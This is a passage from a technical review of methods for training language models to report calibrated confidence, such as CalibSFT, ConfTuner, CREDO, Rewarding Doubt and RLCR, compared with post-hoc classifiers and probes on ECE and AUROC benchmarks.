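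Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out another drawback of sampling. Random variation in the stated number adds its variance to the expected squared error, and averaging several analyses of an answer reduces error in the same way. If a model alternates between 60% and 80% when it should say 70%, its expected squared error is 0.01 higher. It can avoid this by always writing the same number in that situation. It could still write different numbers in different situations, but the models that Fan and colleagues trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO all ended up using, in effect, fewer than ten values.

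These two problems need opposite fixes, because more variety in the sampled numbers gives reinforcement learning more to learn from but makes each number less reliable.

### CalibSFT: widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 training problems, about 1.8 million in all, and replaced the confidence in each response with DCPO's standard target, an equal mixture of the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. The model solved many problems either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 100%. To balance the data, they drew 349 examples for each of the 100 possible targets. They trained the model to imitate the confidence in every example, but the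 reasoning and answer only in the correct ones, so that it would learn to give wrong answers lower confidence without learning to produce them.

They prove that the average target for a question equals the model's chance of getting it right, but the individual targets aren't calibrated. The method gives every right response a target of at least 51% and every wrong one a target of at most 49%, so all the examples marked 70% are right and all those marked 30% are wrong. Drawing the same number of examples at each target also makes the average confidence in the training data 50%, whatever the model's accuracy.

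The effect is visible on easy questions such as those in GSM8K. After CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B answered 95% of them correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. With accuracy that high, nearly all of the error must be underconfidence. Reinforcement learning largely corrected this, and after RLCR the ECE was back to 0.03. CalibSFT therefore makes more sense as a step before reinforcement learning than as the final stage of training.

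Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT on 16 benchmarks, eight of mathematics and eight of other reasoning and factual questions. They combined it with five methods: RLCR, DCPO, CoCA, C3RL and Rewarding Doubt, which they call ReDoubt. CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers, C3RL has it give confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9, and ReDoubt trains confidence in a second stage. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

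| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
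| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved, and accuracy did not fall. ECE fell in 61 of 80 comparisons on individual benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds, and the calibration gains were much larger than the differences between seeds.

It is less certain that the variety itself helps. CalibSFT also lowers the model's confidence before reinforcement learning begins, which would be useful even if the model still wrote only a few numbers. On the non-mathematical benchmarks, the RLCR model's effective number of values rose from 7 to 73, but its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so many of the new values apparently carry little information. When Wang and colleagues left out the balancing step, the model effectively used 3 values instead of 30 before reinforcement learning, but its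 AUROC was slightly higher (0.82 against 0.80) and its ECE only slightly worse (0.16 against 0.14). Running the same reinforcement learning from both models would show how much the variety matters.

### Words, digits or percentages

The scale itself also makes a difference. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on four of them, again with and without CalibSFT.

| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other |
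|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Whole numbers, 0 to 9 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.26 → 0.17 |
| Probability, steps of 0.05 | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Probability, steps of 0.01 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.33 → 0.18 |

(The two probability formats have the same results without CalibSFT, presumably because they share a single run.)

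On mathematics, finer scales were better. On the other questions, without CalibSFT, the three words had the lowest calibration error, but this may be due to the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted "high" as 75%, so a model using words could never express more than 75% confidence. This limits overconfidence on hard questions, but a model that says "high" throughout an easy test and gets 95% right has an ECE of 0.20.

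### ConfTuner: scoring every number at once

A sampled number tells the model only about itself. But once a checker has marked the answer, the Brier penalty of every other number is known too. If the answer is wrong, 90% would have cost 0.81 and 20% would have cost 0.04, whichever the model happened to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use all of them. Their loss, the tokenized Brier score, is the average penalty over the numbers that the model could write, weighted by their probabilities:

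L = Σ πᵢ · (qᵢ − c)²

Here qᵢ runs over 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, πᵢ is the probability that the model writes qᵢ, and c is the outcome, as before. If the model writes 90% with probability 0.7 and 20% with probability 0.3, the loss on a wrong answer is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² ≈ 0.58. The πᵢ are smooth functions of the model's weights, so training can minimize this loss by gradient descent, without a reward.

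Their theorem is that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance p of being right. The reason is short. The expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σ πᵢ · (qᵢ − p)²

and a weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest term. With a chance of 66.7%, the model should always write 67%.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, using one answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other question sets, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AUROC rose to between 0.67 and 0.69 for all three. The Qwen model remained badly calibrated even on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.42.

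ConfTuner is fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what the loss would do while a model's accuracy is changing. The loss also gives only a small update to a number that the model almost never writes, a limit that isn't apparent from the theorem. This is because its gradient is exactly the average of the updates that a sampled number with a Brier reward would produce, including the factor πᵢ. Using the loss directly removes the randomness of sampling but keeps that factor.

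### When a reward and a direct loss agree

The same relation holds when a model chooses among options and its confidence is the probability it gives each one. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that reads a court communication and decides, for example, which unit of a public legal office should handle it. The model returns a probability for each option and generates no text.

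Let πⱼ be the probability of option j, and let yⱼ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is not. One could train the model by reinforcement learning, sampling an option and giving it the reward yⱼ − πⱼ, the outcome minus the probability. The average update is then

Σ πⱼ · (yⱼ − πⱼ) · ∇ log πⱼ = Σ (yⱼ − πⱼ) · ∇πⱼ

because πⱼ · ∇ log πⱼ = ∇πⱼ. The Brier score summed over all the options is B = Σ (πⱼ − yⱼ)², and its gradient is 2 · Σ (πⱼ − yⱼ) · ∇πⱼ. The average update is therefore

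−½ ∇B

Reinforcement learning with this reward moves the model, on average, in the same direction as minimizing the Brier score, at half the step size.

Rewarding a sampled confidence gives noisier updates than the direct loss. Suppose there are only two options, "right" and "wrong", and the model gives 90% to "right" for an answer that is wrong. Nine times out of ten it samples "right", the reward is −0.9, and training lowers the score (the log-odds of "right") by 0.09. One time in ten it samples "wrong", the reward is +0.9, and training lowers the score by 0.81. The average decrease is 0.162, which the direct loss gives every time, but the standard deviation of a single sample is 0.22, larger than the average. Antunes and colleagues recommend applying proper scoring rules directly when the right answers are known, because this reaches the same optimum as the policy gradient of such a reward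 without its variance.

The identity holds only if we treat the πⱼ in the reward as a constant when taking the gradient, and if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or limit the size of the update. Computing the direct loss also requires knowing whether each option is right, while computing the reward requires this only for the option the model sampled. For confidence, this requirement is easy to meet, because once the checker has marked the answer, we can score every possible confidence. But the checker marks only the answers the model writes, so the answers themselves still need reinforcement learning.

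### CREDO: reading confidence from two tokens

CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, divides the work along this line. It trains the answers by RLVR and the confidence by a direct loss in the same run. The model writes its solution and an analysis of what might be wrong, much as in RLCR, but no number follows. Fan and colleagues add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and read the confidence from the scores z that the model gives them:

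q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_high − z_low)))

If the high token's score exceeds the low token's by 1, the confidence is 73%. The confidence can be any value between 0 and 1, and doesn't depend on which token the model then writes. The loss is (q − target)², where q is the confidence and the target is the average of outcome and group accuracy, as in DCPO and CalibSFT. The answer and the analysis are rewarded separately, as in DCPO.

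CREDO also uses the confidence to weight each answer in training. Answers whose gap between confidence and outcome is larger than the group's average get somewhat more weight. On mathematics, a wrong answer at 90% confidence in a group whose average gap is 0.3 gets a weight of 1 + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.15.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming, with three seeds for each method.

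| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

The finer scale gives users more choice over how confident a model must be before it answers. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 different thresholds and DCPO offered 22. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 98.6% right and DCPO 95.8%. However, the CREDO model's text contains only the word-like token, so the software has to read the token probabilities and display the number.

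DCPO had a higher calibration error on mathematics here than plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 for the same method and base model. The test sets differ, but the gap suggests that results for these methods depend a good deal on who runs them.

Part of the improvement requires no new training. Fan and colleagues also tested the models that write a number by replacing the sampled digits with an average of all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the GRPO model, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, higher than RLCR's AUROC with sampled numbers. Even a model trained only for correctness evidently contains information about which answers are doubtful, and sampling a single number loses much of that information. The GRPO model's ECE hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, so it remained overconfident.

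They then changed the source of the confidence and the training signal separately. These are results for one seed on mathematics.

| Source of confidence | Training signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | Direct loss (CREDO) | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Two tokens | Reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Average over digits | Direct loss | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Separate output on a GRPO model | Direct loss | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

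The direct loss makes a large difference with the two tokens. The third row is harder to explain, because the average over digits is also a smooth function of the weights, so by Fan and colleagues' argument a direct loss should work there too. Yet the model ranked its answers much worse than the GRPO model, which used the same kind of average with no calibration training. Either digits are hard to train this way, or something went wrong in that run. In the last row, the confidence comes from an extra output that plays no part in training the answers, and its calibration is nearly as good as CREDO's. The gap was wider on code, with an ECE of 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052.

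The evidence that CREDO improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it improves calibration. Fan and colleagues varied the weight on the direct loss, using the same seed. Accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% at the standard weight of 0.03, but 71.5%, 70.8% and 71.6% at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, about the same as for GRPO and DCPO. On code, it was 61.4% at the standard weight and about 58% at the others. These figures come from the same test sets as the main results, so the advantage of the standard weight may be partly luck, although it did well with all three seeds on mathematics. Calibration didn't depend on the standard weight in this way, and ECE on mathematics was between 0.089 and 0.123 at every weight above zero.

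CREDO's gradients can also be weak. The gradient with respect to the score difference is 2(q − target) · q(1 − q), and q(1 − q) is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. For a wrong answer with a target of 0, the gradient is 0.29 at 60% confidence but only 0.02 at 99%. A logarithmic loss would give 0.60 and 0.99. Still, CREDO applies its gradient after every response, while a model that samples numbers must first sample a better one by chance.

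### Several answers, each with a probability

From a single confidence, the reader learns how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not what the alternatives are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses a version of RLCR in which the model lists K answers with a confidence for each. A doctor who reads "50%, 30% and 10%" beside three diagnoses learns which other conditions to test for. If only one diagnosis can be right, the remaining 10% is the chance that the right one isn't on the list. The reader can also check whether the confidences for mutually exclusive answers add up to more than 100%. If they do, as with 60, 50 and 40%, they can't all be calibrated.

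With honest confidence, an answer that has a chance p of being right contributes

p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model should list the K answers most likely to be right. But the reward is a sum over the answers and doesn't depend on their order, so training gives the model no reason to put its best answer first. This may be why the first diagnosis from the model of Puri and colleagues was right less often than the single answer of an ordinary RLCR model. A user who wants a single answer should take the one with the highest confidence, wherever it stands in the list.

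### Hedging phrases and internal uncertainty

People more often express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Training a model to give numerical confidence can also make such phrases better calibrated. Li and colleagues asked their ConfTuner version of Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words, and used GPT-4o to convert the phrases into percentages. The average ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.11 when the model gave numbers and 0.19 when the original Llama hedged in words. AUROC was 0.68, as good as with numbers.

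Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, a method from June 2026, trains hedging phrases directly, aiming to match them to the model's internal uncertainty. RLCR and its relatives instead aim to match confidence to accuracy.

The difference between faithful and calibrated confidence matters whenever a model is consistently wrong. Suppose it answers a question twenty times and names the same wrong city in eighteen of them. If agreement between samples measures internal uncertainty, the model is 90% sure, and "almost certainly" faithfully describes its state. But if only half of the answers it gives with this much agreement are right, the phrase is overconfident by 40 points. Confidence can also be calibrated but unfaithful, as when a model always states its average accuracy even though some of its answers never vary and others change with every sample.

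Training a model to match its hedging to its internal uncertainty requires no reference answers, so in principle a developer could do it with questions that no checker can mark. But the hedging can only be as reliable as the internal uncertainty. If RLVR concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers without making them more accurate, a model that hedges faithfully will sound more certain.

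## How does concurrent training compare with calibration fitted afterwards?

A developer can get usable confidence from a finished RLVR model without retraining it from the start. Post-hoc calibration leaves the model unchanged, and staged calibration adds a second round of training. Both can avoid the small loss of accuracy that RLCR seems to cause on the training task, so concurrent training is worth choosing only if it has some other advantage.

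### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, converts a confidence q into log-odds z, divides them by a temperature T, and converts the result back into a probability:

q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)), where z = ln(q / (1 − q))

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. To choose the temperature, the developer finds the value that gives the lowest average log penalty on held-out questions with known answers.

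Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 60 held-out answers and 80% on another 60. The best temperature for the results below is T = 2, which replaces the odds with their square root.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Odds | Odds after scaling | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 of 60 (75%) | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 80% | 40 of 60 (67%) | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Temperature scaling lowers ECE from 0.14 to zero but leaves AUROC at 0.55. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, and temperature scaling, like any strictly increasing function of q, preserves that order. Ranking the answers better requires information that the original confidence doesn't contain.

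A temperature also can't move a confidence across 50%. If a model states 95% on obscure questions and gets 12% of them right, even a very large T can't lower the confidence below 50%. Adding an offset to the log-odds solves this problem. But neither parameter helps if a model always states 100%, as the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues nearly does, because the log-odds are then infinite. The developer can only replace the 100% with the model's accuracy on held-out questions.

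### A second model or a linear probe

Damani and colleagues trained a correctness classifier on solutions from their finished RLVR model, each marked right or wrong. The classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, learned to predict the mark from the question x and the solution y. One version minimized the log penalty and another minimized the squared error. Neither penalty can encourage deliberate errors, because the answers are already fixed.

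The linear probe is much smaller. After the RLVR model has processed a question and its own solution, its last layer contains a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), that represents them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · φ(x, y)))

Training changes only the weights θ. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it can use only what a weighted sum of those numbers can extract.

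### The results against RLCR

Three papers compare a post-hoc estimator with RLCR. For Damani and colleagues, the table uses the classifier trained with the log penalty.

| Paper, model and training questions | Tested on | ECE, post-hoc | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, post-hoc | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | six other sets | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
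| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| | five other sets | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | mathematics | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| | other sets | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | mathematics | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| | other sets | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | mathematics | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
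| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, programming | programming | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR is only slightly ahead, and the 95% intervals of the two AUROCs overlap. On mathematics, the post-hoc estimators from Damani and colleagues and from Lee and Lee rank answers clearly better than RLCR does. Weak written analyses may explain part of this gap. After a short supervised warm-up on better analyses, RLCR reached the same AUROC as the classifier, 0.78, and a slightly lower ECE, 0.08.

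Outside the training domain, RLCR does better on average on both measures in all four comparisons, although its ECE is only 0.02 to 0.08 lower. The results differ widely between datasets. After training on HotpotQA, the log-penalty classifier had a lower ECE than RLCR on CommonsenseQA (0.18 against 0.30) and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K (0.07 against 0.20), but RLCR had a much lower ECE on SimpleQA (0.34 against 0.64).

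The classifier trained on squared error did far better still on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.06. It seems to have done so by giving low confidence to almost every answer, which suits SimpleQA because the model is usually wrong there. Its ECE was 0.37 on TriviaQA, 0.42 on CommonsenseQA and 0.63 on GSM8K. Since 80% of the GSM8K answers were right, that last figure implies an average confidence of about 17%. The low confidence may come from training on HotpotQA questions, which often lacked the necessary paragraphs, and the model was more often wrong when they did. Questions from the other datasets come with no paragraphs at all, so the classifier may have treated them all as questions with missing evidence.

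Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR generalizes better than the classifiers. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, it must keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy changes, and it can use the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. Their ablation supports the first reason, since the RLCR model was slightly worse calibrated than the classifier when they tested it without the written analysis.

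Only Ma and colleagues found that a post-hoc estimator did badly in-domain. Their DCPO method, which trains answers and confidence with separate rewards, had an ECE of 0.128 on mathematics, compared with 0.271 for the estimator. They conclude that RLVR distorts a model's internal representation so much that post-hoc methods can't repair its calibration.

The estimator can't support that conclusion, because it has no access to the model's internal representation. It is a small three-layer network whose input is the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens as the model writes. It was also trained to predict the model's average accuracy over 20 attempts at a question, not to separate right responses from wrong ones to the same question. It did worse than even the GRPO model's unprocessed token probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.248 and an AUROC of 0.749, while the estimator's AUROC was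 0.575. Fan and colleagues trained a separate confidence output on a GRPO model and got an AUROC of 0.902 on mathematics, so a model trained only for correctness evidently still contains information about whether its responses are right.

Better concurrent methods may close the gap in ranking. Lee and Lee have the model state one confidence in its reasoning, r, and another in its answer, q. They then subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward:

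Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − λ₁ · (q − r)²

Wrong answer: −q² − λ₂ · r²

Qwen3-8B trained with this reward matched the post-hoc estimator's AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics and had a lower ECE (0.15 against 0.20). Its ECE was also lower outside mathematics (0.17 against 0.24). For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator ranked mathematics answers better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.60.

Part of the improvement in ECE may come from a bias in the reward. If both weights equal λ and the answer has a chance p of being right, the best reasoning confidence is r = p · q, and the best answer confidence is then

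q = p / (1 + λ · p(1 − p))

The stated confidence that maximizes the model's reward is always below p, the true chance that its answer is correct. With λ = 1 and p = 50%, for example, the best confidence to state is 40%. This bias lowers calibration error where models are overconfident, as they were on most of these tests, but would raise it on easier questions.

### Two simple baselines

The comparisons in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* don't include any simple rescaling, so they don't show how much of each result a developer could get with almost no effort. One such baseline gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on held-out questions of the training kind. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, that accuracy is 46% for the RLVR model trained on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and 69% for the one trained on mathematics.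 The baseline's scores can be calculated from the accuracies they report for each dataset. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

| Training questions | Tested on | Constant confidence | Classifier, log penalty | Classifier, squared error | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.22 | 0.09, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.21, 0.21 |
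| Mathematics | mathematics | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 0.25, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.27, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.28 |

Outside the training domain, neither classifier beat the constant on either measure. RLCR beat it after training on HotpotQA but only matched it after training on mathematics. The mathematics-trained RLCR model still ranked answers somewhat better than a constant, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.50. On the mathematics tests, all four methods had the same ECE, and only the Brier score showed that the classifiers and RLCR had learned something about individual answers.

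Rescaling might also have helped the classifiers. On 500 held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, the log-penalty classifier had an ECE of 0.13. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance on so few questions. Fitting a temperature on other questions of this kind could probably have removed some of the difference.

The second missing baseline is rescaling the model's token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the RLVR model gave its answer tokens ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did (0.72 against 0.69), and rescaling could correct the overconfidence in these probabilities. In the mathematics tests of Ma and colleagues, the GRPO model's token probabilities had almost the same average AUROC as RLCR's stated confidence (0.749 against 0.753), and the GRPO model was 4 points more accurate.

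This wouldn't always work, because the ranking must already be good. Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model on mathematics, and its answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52 in that domain. A single temperature also suits only one level of difficulty. The GRPO model's ECE was 0.05 on MATH-500 and 0.47 on AIME 2025, so a temperature high enough to correct the overconfidence on AIME 2025 would make the model underconfident on MATH-500.

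### Training confidence in a second round

Staged training uses the model itself to judge its answers, so it needs no second model. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) treat confidence as a bet, in which higher confidence earns more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it is prompted with that answer and writes a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence. Dividing this number by 10 gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reward is its log score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. To avoid an infinite penalty, they keep the confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

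PPO applies this reward only to the confidence, so the model can't gain from a deliberate error. The updates still change weights that the model uses for answering, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points for all five models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TriviaQA and compared with a trained probe. Both were also tested on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Each table cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

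| Tested on | Before training | Trained probe | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35, 0.59 | 0.02, 0.82 | 0.02, 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28, 0.54 | 0.48, 0.54 | 0.29, 0.64 |
| MedQA | 0.45, 0.51 | 0.21, 0.55 | 0.11, 0.66 |

The results resemble those for RLCR. On TriviaQA, the probe had a slightly lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt for all five models. Rewarding Doubt ranked answers better for four of them, while the probe was slightly ahead for Gemma-2-9B (0.869 against 0.865). Outside TriviaQA, the probe did much worse than Rewarding Doubt. The lead on unfamiliar questions therefore requires neither concurrent training nor a written analysis, since Rewarding Doubt trains confidence afterwards and its model writes only a number.

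The comparison with the probe is imperfect because the two methods judged different answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 25% in the probe's test and 42% in the other method's. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several right answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues report an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.695 in one place, but 0.106 and 0.727 in another for what seems to be the same set-up. Both results are better than the probe's ECE of 0.112 and AUROC of 0.648.

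Their probe was also far better than the one Damani and colleagues trained, which had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA. The two papers used different questions, models and methods of building the probe, so we can't infer much about what probes can do from a weak one in a single paper.

SaySelf (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, trains a model to express its confidence along with a written rationale. According to Damani and colleagues, its reinforcement learning uses the Brier score. They also point out that both groups developed and tested their methods on tasks without long reasoning, which is why Damani and colleagues built their own staged version for a reasoning model.

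### Does the timing matter?

That staged version starts from the finished RLVR model and trains its confidence with the Brier score as the only reward. It is the closest available test of whether to train confidence during task training or after it.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, then classifier (log penalty) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
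| RLVR, then confidence training | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's advantage over the staged model is larger than their ECEs of 0.03 and 0.08 suggest. The staged model's AUROC was 0.53, so its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It would have got the same Brier score, 0.24, by stating its average accuracy of 62% as its confidence every time. It seems to have learned little more than that average.

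Damani and colleagues offer two explanations. An RLVR model may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied, or learning the two objectives together may improve performance on both. The first explanation fits the later finding that reinforcement learning does little to reinforce confidence numbers that a model rarely writes. RLCR starts from the base model, which varies its confidence somewhat. If the first explanation is right, the order of training matters less than the collapse of the model's confidence onto one number, and a supervised step that first widens the range might make the staged method work.

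The two runs differ in more than timing. The staged run updated only the analysis and the confidence, while RLCR updated the whole response, so it could also change how the model reasons. The RLVR model had also never written an analysis before its second round. A cleaner test would apply the same reward to the same tokens in both runs and vary only when confidence training begins.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* has an ablation that may come closer to this comparison. DCPO normally trains on-policy, using responses the current model has just written. When Ma and colleagues removed on-policy training, accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. They conclude that training confidence off-policy can interfere with reasoning the model has already learned.

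Their appendix describes a staged procedure that starts from the GRPO model after 120 steps and continues for another 80 with only a Brier reward. If the ablation used this procedure, it replaced DCPO's reward as well as changing the timing. The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the GRPO model already fell to 57.4% when they merely asked it for a confidence, only about a point above the ablation's result. The ablation was considerably better calibrated than that model, with an ECE of 0.223 compared with 0.372.

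Timing made much less difference in the CalibSFT experiments of Wang, Luo and colleagues. They used Rewarding Doubt as the staged method, and before they added their own supervised step, it did about as well as RLCR. Its ECE was slightly higher on mathematics and lower on other questions, and its AUROC was within 0.01 of RLCR's on both. So training confidence second doesn't always produce the near-chance ranking that Damani and colleagues found.

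### The cost of a second model

RLCR needs only one model. A developer who instead adds a full-sized classifier to a 7-billion-parameter model must keep both in memory and retrain the classifier whenever the answering model changes enough to make different mistakes.

RLCR doesn't clearly use less compute per answer, though. The analysis and the confidence make up more than half of its average response on HotpotQA. The model generates these tokens one at a time, whereas a classifier can read a finished solution in a single pass and return a probability. Leaving out the analysis saves most of these tokens, but then RLCR's calibration is no better than the classifier's. A probe avoids both the long analysis and the separate classifier pass, and so does Rewarding Doubt, which adds only the few tokens of the number itself. Training Rewarding Doubt took seven days per run on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre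 GPU.

Because a classifier leaves the answering model unchanged, a developer can add one to a model already in use without checking whether the model's answers have become worse. The developer can also refit the classifier for a new kind of question using only labelled examples, whereas RLCR would need another reinforcement learning run.

### Combining the two

Concurrent training and rescaling correct different faults, so a developer could use both. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA ranked its answers by confidence fairly well, but its average stated confidence was only about 61%, 30 points below its accuracy. Fitting a temperature and an offset on a sample of labelled CommonsenseQA questions should remove most of this underconfidence and keep the ranking. The same correction would also fix the RLVR model's average confidence, but its ranking would stay at chance level.

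In tests by Damani and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well on RLVR and RLCR responses, so adding a large classifier to RLCR seems less useful. Smaller classifiers did better on RLCR responses than on RLVR responses, which could matter to a developer who can't run a second full-sized model.

A test of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, gives some weak evidence that rescaling can help even a model trained for calibration. Given a document or record and a set of questions, such as which of several options applies, Jev returns a probability for each possible answer rather than generating text. Antunes and colleagues report that TypeSafe calls its training objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has published neither the architecture nor the method, so outsiders can't tell how the training separates accuracy from calibration. In the test,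 reported on a company's own blog, a temperature fitted on 50 labelled examples cut Jev's error by a third, but a single test with so few labels can't establish how large the benefit usually is.

Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which swapping the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change which answer the model prefers. The same comparison found that a classifier fine-tuned for each task was more accurate than the general models on almost every labelled benchmark.

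Antunes and colleagues plan to use both approaches for their own smaller decision model by training it with proper scoring rules, then measuring and adjusting its calibration separately for each type of question. They also plan a separate adjustment for the option "none of these", because a model can be well calibrated when it chooses between the listed options and still misjudge how often none of them is right.

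## Does trained confidence hold up on unfamiliar questions?

Confidence training carries over only partly to new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with RLCR on HotpotQA. On other datasets, the model ranked its answers by confidence almost as well, but its stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right. After training on mathematics, both its ranking and its calibration were worse outside mathematics.

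One possible reason is that a model can learn to predict its own success either from how strongly it favors an answer, which works for any question, or from its usual accuracy on a certain kind of question, which works only for that kind.

### Accuracy and consistency

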